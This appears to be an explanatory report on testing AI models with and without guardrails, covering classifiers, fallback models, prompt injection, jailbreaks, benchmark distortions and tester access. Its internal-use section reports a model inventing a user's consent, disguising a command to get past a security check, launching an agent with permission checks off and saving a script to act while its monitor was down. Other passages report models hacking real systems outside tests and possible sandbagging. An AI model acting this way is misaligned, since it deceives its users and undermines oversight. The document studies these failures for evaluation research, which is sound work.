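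The competition results also show why developers are difficult to compare. An attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 tries against Fable 5.1, the most resistant model, and a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Claude models ran with their blocking classifiers on but without defences specific to prompt injection. Gray Swan tested the other models as their developers offer them to the public, and Anthropic notes that these versions "may or may not include additional safeguards".

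A fallback can also make the whole system more likely to help with misuse. Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour, on Fable 5.1 with all classifiers and fallbacks active. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on overall alignment because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that these older models are less able to give dangerous help.

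The audit does not isolate the effect of fallback, because the two configurations differed in two ways. Only Fable 5.1 had cybersecurity classifiers. When a classifier fired, Fable 5.1 fell back to another model, while Mythos 5.1 stopped. Running Fable 5.1 with blocking instead of fallback would separate the two effects.

### Intercepted attempts without a total

The 5.1 card comes closest to disclosing interceptions in its account of internal use. Anthropic monitors its own staff's work with the model and describes three attempts that auto mode blocked:

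- A helper agent refused to post a code review without the user's direct order. Fable 5.1 started another helper and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had written only the word "post".
- A faulty security check was blocking every command to the version-control system. Fable 5.1 rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it.
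- While testing some new tools, Fable 5.1 tried to launch another agent with its permission checks switched off.

Anthropic mentions no block in two other cases. In one, a check required the user's approval for a deletion, and Fable 5.1 got past it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In the other, auto mode's classifier was down, and a near-final version of the model wrote and saved a script for running commands during future outages.

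These cases show more about the model than a clean delivered rate would. In the first and fourth, the model invented a person's consent, which is hard to explain as a misreading of vague instructions. But readers can't calculate a miss rate from the five examples, because Anthropic picked them as illustrations and does not say how many similar actions auto mode blocked or let through.

### Which figures are usually missing

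The table below sorts the main tests in the 5.1 card by what Anthropic disclosed about each. "Not reported" means that the card's account of that test has no such figure:

| Test | Configuration | Results with and without guardrails | Attempts intercepted | Guardrail miss rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | All safeguards off | Without only | None possible | Does not apply | Does not apply |
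| Cybersecurity classifiers | Classifiers on labelled examples | Does not apply | Does not apply | Zero or close to it | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |
| Harmful requests | Bare model, with and without a system prompt | Without only | None possible | Not reported | Only the model's own refusals |
| Malicious tasks in Claude Code | Bare model with a system prompt | Without only | None possible | Not reported | Only the model's own failures to help |
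| Prompt injection | Blocking classifiers on, other guardrails off or on | Both | Not reported | Rough estimate possible | Not reported |
| Internal use | Guardrails active | With only | Examples but no total | Not reported | Not reported |

No test in the table has a total for intercepted attempts. Three of them ran without a guardrail, so no attempts were intercepted. In the prompt injection tests, guardrails were running, but Anthropic published only the attacks that succeeded.

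The miss rate is almost as scarce, and the one direct measurement comes from labelled examples. The tests of harmful requests provide attempts and the classifier tests provide a miss rate, but they cover different material. Multiplying the two would combine drug questions in seven languages with a classifier's score on hacking.

Some gaps come from decisions about what to publish rather than from measurement. Before publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The model's review described the draft as accurate but raised reservations about omissions. One was that the draft covered two observations only in general terms, though staff had grouped them with a similar published sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that both observations came from outside partners, whose approval it needed to describe them, and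 that it considered neither as concerning as the published incident.

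## What can outside testers see?

Outside testers could fill some of the gaps that system cards leave, since they choose their own questions. But most of them have the same access to a model as any customer, so they too are testing the model with its guardrails. Several benchmarking organisations had this problem in June 2026 when they tried to measure Claude Fable 5's abilities.

Testers saw different things when a classifier fired, depending on the product. On the API, Anthropic blocked the request unless testers had turned on the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. The consumer apps and Claude Code fell back automatically. The apps notified the user, while Claude Code showed the switch only in a separate log entry. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

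The article describes a choice between a "pure" score, which tries to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus 4.8, and a "practical" score, which includes the refusals and fallback answers that customers get. Nobody outside Anthropic could check either score against Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, because the company had not released it publicly.

### One model, several scores

*Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports many refusals on the API, especially for questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI therefore ran its tests with the fallback on, and Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

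Assuming both figures come from the same run, they put a lower bound on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, which neither measures directly. The 37.6-point gap between them is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Opus 4.8 may also have got some refused questions wrong, but only 6.8% of all answers were wrong, so Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. It answered the rest, and its correct answers made up 55.56% of the whole test, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. The 55.56% score is low mostly because the classifiers fired so often on science questions.

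An average score can hide the effect of refusals almost completely. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before release, published only blended scores, which count answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, together with Fable 5's own. It recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible, since ordinary use presumably involves fewer hard science questions than a benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 handling 9% of the tasks. Fable 5's accuracy on the other 91% could have been from 48% to 58%, depending on how many of the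 rerouted questions Opus 4.8 got right.

When testers publish counts, readers can work out the third figure exactly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The published percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks, 28 of which Fable 5.1 solved alone. It therefore solved 42% of the 67 tasks it attempted without help, almost twice the blended score.

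| Test | Fallback answers included | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Only tasks Fable did alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89–100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 | 53% | 44–53% | 48–58% |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.0% | Not reported | 22.8% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86% |

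The ranges, and the last column for the two Fable 5.1 tests, are calculated from the published figures.

The last column could overstate Fable's score, because the classifiers determined which tasks it did alone. Its score is too high if those tasks were easier than the rest. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, addressed this by comparing models on the same subset. On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, it passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%.

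The reported figures for that test are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Mixing 22.8% and 17.6% in those proportions gives 21.0%, but the reported composite is 22.0%, which would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted partial diversions differently. A one-point discrepancy matters little here, but GPT-5.5's overall lead over Fable 5 was only two points.

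In long tasks, guardrails often block a model after it has started work. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Typically, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of words) and run four commands. A tester who keeps the record of such a run can see what the model was doing when the guardrail stopped it, but the final status alone doesn't distinguish the run from a request blocked at the start.

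Data retention rules can keep outside testers from running their evaluations. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because this requirement would have exposed its private questions.

### Why safety testers may not notice

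Safety testers test the same mixture of model, guardrail and fallback, but their tests usually count a block as a success, while tests of ability count it as a failure. A sudden drop in science scores prompts someone to investigate, but a perfect safety score may not.

Suppose a tester sends Fable 5 1,000 dangerous biology questions with the fallback off. The classifiers block 990, and the model refuses the other ten. The system gets a perfect score, but only those ten refusals are evidence about the model. They are consistent with a model that would attempt up to about 26% of similar questions, and they come from the questions the classifiers rated least dangerous. Such a result is plausible, since Vals AI reportedly found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

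With the fallback on, the tester would mostly be grading Opus 4.8, as happened in Anthropic's later prompt injection tests of coding agents.

### A guardrail that users could not see

Testers could not count how often one of Fable 5's original guardrails intervened. It covered requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed the guardrail in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

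Testers who read the card knew that the guardrail existed but could not tell when it had acted. A weakened answer came with no refusal label, error or change of model, so it would have looked like a lack of ability. The guardrail affected only 0.03% of traffic, but that share might include most of the questions used to test AI research skills. The visible classifiers were similarly uneven, causing fallbacks in under 5% of sessions on average but on roughly 40% of GPQA Diamond.

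Anthropic and other developers track how well models can do AI research because a model that speeds up AI development could make other risks arrive sooner. An outside test could have underestimated this skill in Fable 5, and the tester would have had no way to correct the result.

Anthropic added the guardrail because it did not want to help other developers build similarly risky systems without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical enforcement would reach the people most willing to break those terms. Secrecy could also have made the guardrail harder to get around, since someone who knows a request was blocked can reword it and try again. But Anthropic could have hidden blocks from ordinary users and still given trusted testers a log of them.

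Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". The next day, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the guardrail visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

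Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, two days after the launch. The new version describes a guardrail that sends the request to an Opus model, as the biology and cybersecurity guardrails do. Testers could then count these requests and leave them out of a pure score.

### Tests with guardrails relaxed or off

The simplest way for a tester to see how a model behaves without its guardrails is to get the developer to switch them off. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some of the guardrails outside its own models so that they would not interrupt the other's tests.

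OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In jailbreak tests meant to measure the models' own safety training, the Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They did well when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, but that test may have been easier for Claude because OpenAI reused, word for word, prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models.

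The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty. That interpretation holds only if the refusals came from the models themselves, which is easier to believe when the external filters are turned off.

In its half of the exercise, Anthropic found that o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The exercise had partly removed the guardrails that might have stopped a ChatGPT user from receiving the same instructions. In its own report, OpenAI likewise presents the results as evidence of what models might attempt, not of how likely harm is in the real world.

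*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes December 2026 tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article about the test, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, we can be 95% confident from 12 successes in 12 runs that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

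The result is strong evidence of what the model can do to a network like this one, but real targets differ. The simulated network was smaller than most corporate networks, and it had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test does not show the limit of a model's ability.

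The test contains no evidence about how often OpenAI's public guardrails would miss such an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. A miss rate for single requests would not be enough to answer the question either, because even the fastest attack takes hours and gives a guardrail many chances to intervene. OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards for the public release after the institute had tested an earlier version. The test is a closer guide for approved security professionals, who are offered a more permissive version that OpenAI still monitors.

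The phrase "safeguards disabled" is ambiguous, like "pre-mitigation". It could mean that OpenAI turned off only the external classifiers, which leaves the bare model, or that it also supplied a version trained to refuse less. Thesis9 takes the phrase to include the safety training. If only the classifiers were off, the runs also show that the bare model did not refuse when the institute asked it to carry out the attack.

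Testing without guardrails has its own risks. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents from that July. One happened during the UK institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 also went beyond the scope of the test. With its cybersecurity classifiers off, GPT-5.6 Sol twice used real accounts and services outside the simulated network. The institute's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The other incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. As in Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

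OpenAI then announced a review of how it handles testers' requests for lowered safeguards, and the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. Internet access was off throughout the December test. Testers who remove a developer's guardrails need their own containment, and a developer has reason to refuse access to testers without it.

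### What red-teaming reports reveal about the layers

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers often publish how much effort the attackers put in and whether they succeeded, but less often which layer stopped them. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs attacks on Fable 5.1 leaves this out.

Anthropic had the original Fable 5 tested by the UK institute, its own staff, other outside testers and participants in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). It concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is a judgment about the model and its guardrails together.

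OpenAI has published how often its models themselves refused requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% and 41% are upper limits on the attempt rate, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless or harmless answer.

If the guardrails missed the same share of attempts for both models, the delivered rate would fall by about four-fifths as well. But the requests that still get past the newer model's training are probably better disguised, and the guardrails may miss a larger share of those too. Outside testers could check this only if OpenAI published what its classifiers did with the requests that Astra did not refuse.

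Other red-teaming deliberately leaves guardrails out to measure the risk if they fail. For the chemical and biological tests in the Fable 5 card, experts mostly used an early helpful-only version. In one trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet, and the model gave significant help beyond what the internet provided. A separate exercise on protecting crops used the final Mythos 5. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. A public user of Fable 5 at launch would have had trouble repeating that work, because the classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

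Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Outside testers who receive such a version would need to check for the same behavior.

### What access do testers need?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

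| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Limited view of the model's internal activity | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability |

They link the levels to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

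Testers do not need the deepest level of access to separate the model's behavior from the effect of its guardrails. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can only send requests can still estimate how much protection the filters give, if the developer lets them query a helpful-only model and disable the classifiers. But testers who have only the commercial product may find that the guardrails hide what the model can do and that usage limits prevent them from collecting a large enough sample.

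Outside testers therefore first need to run the bare model on the same cases as the wrapped system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 in cybersecurity and biology had versions with and without safety mitigations. Some other testers could read the model's written reasoning, which helps to tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

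Testers also need the guardrail's logs. With Fable 5, Claude Code users could tell which model had answered only from a log entry. The guardrail on AI development was hidden and had no such entry, so users could not tell when it had fired. A useful log would record which guardrail fired, at what point in the run, and what the model had produced by then.

Third, outside testers need to know when the developer retunes a guardrail. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it again with added safeguards, Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, repeated its tests. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve finding faults in software from records of its operation. It fell by only 2 points on a related category of software tasks and hardly changed on a separate benchmark of office-style agent work. Mercor could attribute the drop to the new safeguards because the re-release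 was public knowledge. Otherwise, it might have mistaken the drop for a decline in the model or an error in the test.

Lack of time restricts how much of this testers can do. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing two configurations at least doubles the number of runs, and sorting the blocked runs adds more time.

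Developers have reason to be cautious. Someone with access to a classifier could learn how to get past it, and a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access limited to what each tester needs, and records of everything a tester does. They conclude that these measures can probably make the risks manageable, although setting them up takes staff time that some companies may not have.

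Testers with access to the data do not always have the right to publish it. OpenAI reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the sample contract terms that OpenAI has released, the outputs of non-public models, including unreleased versions, are confidential. That would normally cover a helpful-only model, and it may also cover a version with its classifiers off. Testers would then need OpenAI's permission to publish the tests that reveal the most about what a model attempts. The AI Security Institute published its December results from a configuration with safeguards off, though a government body may work under different terms.

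## Should an evaluation judge the bare model or the wrapped system?

The same model can look dangerous in a test without guardrails and harmless in a test with them. Some evaluators would judge the wrapped system because that is what people use, while others would judge the bare model because guardrails can fail. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both results.

### The case for judging the wrapped system

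Whether an output does harm often depends on facts that the model cannot see. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the linked page, which the attacker never shows the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

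Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could also ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

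McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the particular road layouts, speed limits and weather a self-driving car will face. Research on the most advanced AI models usually looks at dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model's ability to explain how to make a bomb.

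The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". A test of the bare model might find that it writes excellent malware, but nobody could get malware from the app.

On this view, tests of the bare model can overstate risk. Xin, Chen and colleagues object in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak studies attacked models without the content filters that products usually have. Those studies may therefore have overstated how often the attacks work in practice. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* similarly points out that the sandbox escapes of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off, a configuration that ordinary customers do not get.

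The best reply is that some dangers are properties of the model itself. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They also consider their argument weaker for accidents and prompt injection. It is hard to see how context would excuse an agent that invents its user's consent, as Fable 5.1 did.

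The argument from context also counts against many guardrails. An input filter reads the same request for an email as the model does, and has no more information about the link. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* expresses this as a mathematical limit. A safeguard has to decide before it sees how someone will use the answer, and an attacker can copy a legitimate user's wording and conversation history. If attackers can copy all the evidence, they will get at least some minimum amount of help in the worst case. Trusted credentials can improve safety because they are hard to copy.

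A wrapped system therefore has an advantage on these ambiguous requests only if its guardrails use information the model doesn't have. Vetting customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos, provides such information. So does reviewing an account after hundreds of requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

Some people also use models without the usual guardrails. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal use of models. An unguarded model can also harm companies that are not its customers, as Claude did when it broke into companies' systems during the misconfigured hacking exercises.

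Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals require some testing without guardrails. They want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare defences. Testing a model that refuses requests and sits behind a filter would give that warning too late. They want outside groups to do this work, because a developer that found a dangerous use it could not prevent would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. But they reject treating the result as a verdict on whether the model is safe.

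### The case for judging the model without its guardrails

A guardrail protects people only while it is running and attackers have not found a way past it. The comparison of systems A and B showed how much a guardrail's failure can matter. Evidence from real attackers suggests that guardrails can be easy to bypass.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes a study by security researchers at Cisco Talos, who recovered prompt logs from criminals' computers. The criminals had used commercial coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and split malicious projects into pieces small enough that no single request looked harmful. Talos found no sophisticated disguises and concluded that the guardrails "did not provide much protection".

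These logs show what active criminals did, which no benchmark can. But the logs came from people who were still using the tools. Criminals frustrated by the guardrails may have given up, so the sample probably makes the guardrails look weaker than they are.

An attacker may also be able to remove the protection. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data. They said this made the safeguards trivial to remove. A thief or a disloyal employee could also steal the weights of a version without safeguards that the developer had kept for research.

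These routes give access to different models. Someone who gets past only the external filters still faces the bare model's refusals, but someone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals too.

The difference is small if the bare model is easy to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests, which covered requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. Under attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved almost like a helpful-only model. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggests that its safety training would still stop many attacks if the filters failed.

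The main objection to judging a product this way is that guardrail failures may be possible but rare. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents a theorem that no guardrail can enforce certain rules about a model's outputs without error. The theorem allows infinitely many errors, but it sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate and does not determine how likely a successful attack is or how much harm it would do. A guardrail could fail on infinitely many strange inputs that hardly anyone sends, so evaluators need to measure whether its failures are that rare.

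A rule that ignored guardrails would also give the same result to a developer with excellent guardrails and a developer with none, which would remove one reason to build them. The most capable models would look the most dangerous, whatever their developers had done to protect the public.

Testers can measure how well guardrails hold up against different attackers instead of assuming that they fail. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover everything around the model, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to assess all the layers and combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A combined level would be useful for deciding whether to release a system, but like the delivered rate,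 it could hide which layer provides the protection unless each layer's results were reported too.

### The case for reporting both

Bowen and colleagues argue that a test of what the unmitigated model can do and a test of how the mitigated one responds are more useful together than apart. They set out four combinations:

| Dangerous ability before mitigation | Refusal of dangerous requests after mitigation | What they conclude |
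|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe to offer over the internet, and to release as weights |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe to deploy, but needs stronger mitigations before a more capable model arrives |
| Found | Strong | May be safe over the internet with restrictions, but the weights must stay secret |
| Found | Weak | Needs stronger mitigations before any deployment |

A developer that tested only refusals could not tell the first row from the third, and might release the weights of a dangerous model. Testing only ability would not separate the third row from the fourth. The weak refusals in the second row are easy to overlook while the model does no serious harm, but they matter because the developer may use the same safety methods on a successor that can do harm.

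To demonstrate the idea, the researchers tested four commercial models from 2024. They measured the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a benchmark of chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open requests that sounded more like an attacker's. The researchers kept the 39 requests that a guard model labelled unsafe and used an AI grader to judge the answers.

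| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. If the limits are 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o falls in the worst row of the earlier table, o1 in the row for capable models with strong refusals, and Claude and Gemini in the safest row.

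The researchers' later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), acknowledges that the limits are arbitrary and that the case study is "not a formal safety evaluation". If the limit for knowledge were 80%, all four models would count as lacking dangerous ability, and in GPT-4o's case, only its successors would need better mitigations.

The sample is also small. With 39 requests, a measured compliance rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 30%, so the test cannot show that the three more cautious models are below the 20% limit. GPT-4o's range, about 35% to 65%, is clearly above the limit. Because a guard model chose the 39 requests, they are all requests that an automated filter can recognise as dangerous. The models might comply more often with dangerous requests that look innocent.

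The researchers had no unmitigated versions of these models, so they used the released versions as a proxy. The released models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers treated their scores as a lower bound on the unmitigated models' knowledge. They also retrained some Llama 3 models to remove most refusals and found that chemistry scores held up, which supports using the proxy. But answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. The case study shows how the two results can change a decision, but it is poor evidence about how dangerous the four models were and provides no evidence about current models.

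Some people see evaluations as support for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. On this view, a developer can stop after showing either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the deployed version reliably refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should also help people plan. A developer relying on a model's inability needs to know whether refusals will work when the next model is more capable, and one relying on refusals needs to know how bad a failure would be.

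Developers can also rely less on the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that this argument would soon fail. It already fails for hacking, since GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK institute's simulated network in every completed run. Developers of such models now have to argue that their countermeasures are strong enough, so the quality of the evidence for that matters more than it did in 2024.

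### What counting each guardrail's interceptions would add

Bowen and colleagues ask for a measure of ability and a measure of how often the mitigated system still complies, which is less than a report of what each guardrail intercepted. They count both the model's own refusals and automatic responses triggered by a separate classifier as refusals. The case study therefore does not show whether o1's compliance rate was low because the model itself declined almost everything or because it often complied and a filter caught most of its answers.

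Evaluators can also run the bare model on the same requests and record what each guardrail blocks in the wrapped system. This would show whether the compliance rate would stay low if the filter changed, and whether safety training or filtering needs improvement.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two ways of protecting an AI agent, testing each on 380 cases built from 12 kinds of attack. No attack took effect under either set-up, so both had an attack success rate of zero.

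In one set-up, external checks blocked high-risk tools unless the platform had recorded an authorisation that the model could not forge, and limited what an authorised action could do. The other set-up relied on a system prompt telling the model to be careful. Its agent still called the malicious tool in 23% of cases, but mostly left out the details the tool needed to do anything. A more competent agent might have filled them in. The set-up with external checks completed all 20 harmless tasks, while the one with the cautious prompt completed none.

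Separate results for each check are also informative. When each ran alone, the authorisation check stopped every attack, while the limits on authorised actions let 6.7% through. The limits may help against an attacker who obtains a real authorisation, but these attacks provide no evidence of that because the authorisation check stopped them all.

Recording attempts would also extend the proposal to the risk of a model deceiving its developers, which it mostly leaves out. Bowen and colleagues designed it for misuse by people, and they accept that tests of ability reveal little about a deceptive model. An agent that tries to disable its monitor may have no more ability than one that doesn't, so the two may differ only in the attempt.

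Interceptions need checking before they are counted as evidence against the model. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that enforces a company's written policies on an agent's tool calls. In a replay of airline and retail customer-service runs that the agent had completed successfully without the gate, the gate would have refused 109 calls. An AI judge that read the policy and the context considered 57 of them permitted. Successful runs probably contain more permitted calls than failed ones, so the proportion may not hold generally. But if the judge was right, counting all 109 as unsafe attempts would have roughly doubled the true number.

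The gate was still worth having. With it, the agent completed 48% of airline tasks without breaking a policy, up from 32%. It also drew attention to violations that the benchmark had ignored. Of the 239 retail tasks that the agent had passed without the gate, 52 contained at least one violation.

### What one success or a better score can prove

A single verified harmful result may be enough to justify restricting access to a model. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how companies test AI agents, gives the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. A failure rate would add little to the evidence that the model has this ability.

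What a harmful answer proves depends on the configuration tested. An answer from a helpful-only model proves that the model has the ability to give such help, and one from the bare model proves that its safety training can fail. Only a harmful answer from the wrapped system proves that such help can still reach users, and even then the result applies to one version of the guardrails.

Evidence of safety is harder to get because testers can try only a finite number of attacks, and a real attacker may search differently. A red-teaming result is therefore evidence about the testers' search.

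Even a real improvement in a guardrail's score may make little difference to users. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines a filter that uses the model's internal activity to rate how harmful a prompt is. With the filter off, 27% of the attack prompts led to harmful output. When the filter blocked the half of prompts it rated most harmful, 42% of the remaining prompts led to harmful output.

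Those percentages mean that out of 100 attack prompts, 27 would have succeeded without the filter. With it, 50 prompts got through and 21 of them succeeded, so the 50 blocks prevented only six harmful answers. Blocking half the prompts at random would have prevented 13 or 14.

If a developer strengthened this filter to block half of the attack prompts instead of a tenth, harmful answers per 100 attacks would fall only from 26 to 21. The drop would be small because the filter tends to block attacks that would have failed anyway, much like the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Llama-2.

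The filter still did better than random blocking, removing about 2.6 times as many successful attacks for the same number of harmless prompts blocked. But its block rate is a bad measure of how much safer the system has become.

### Which configuration suits which decision

*The Illusion of Evaluation* argues that no single passing score can serve every purpose, because evidence that is enough for one decision may not be enough for another. Decision-makers should state the action they are considering, the claim that would justify it, the attacker they have in mind and how much uncertainty they can accept. Many disputes about which configuration to evaluate are easier to settle once someone has named the decision.

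A company choosing between two training methods, for example, should compare the bare models, because a good guardrail can hide the difference between them. WildGuard did this with Qwen3-VL and Pixtral in the text tests by Zhang and colleagues.

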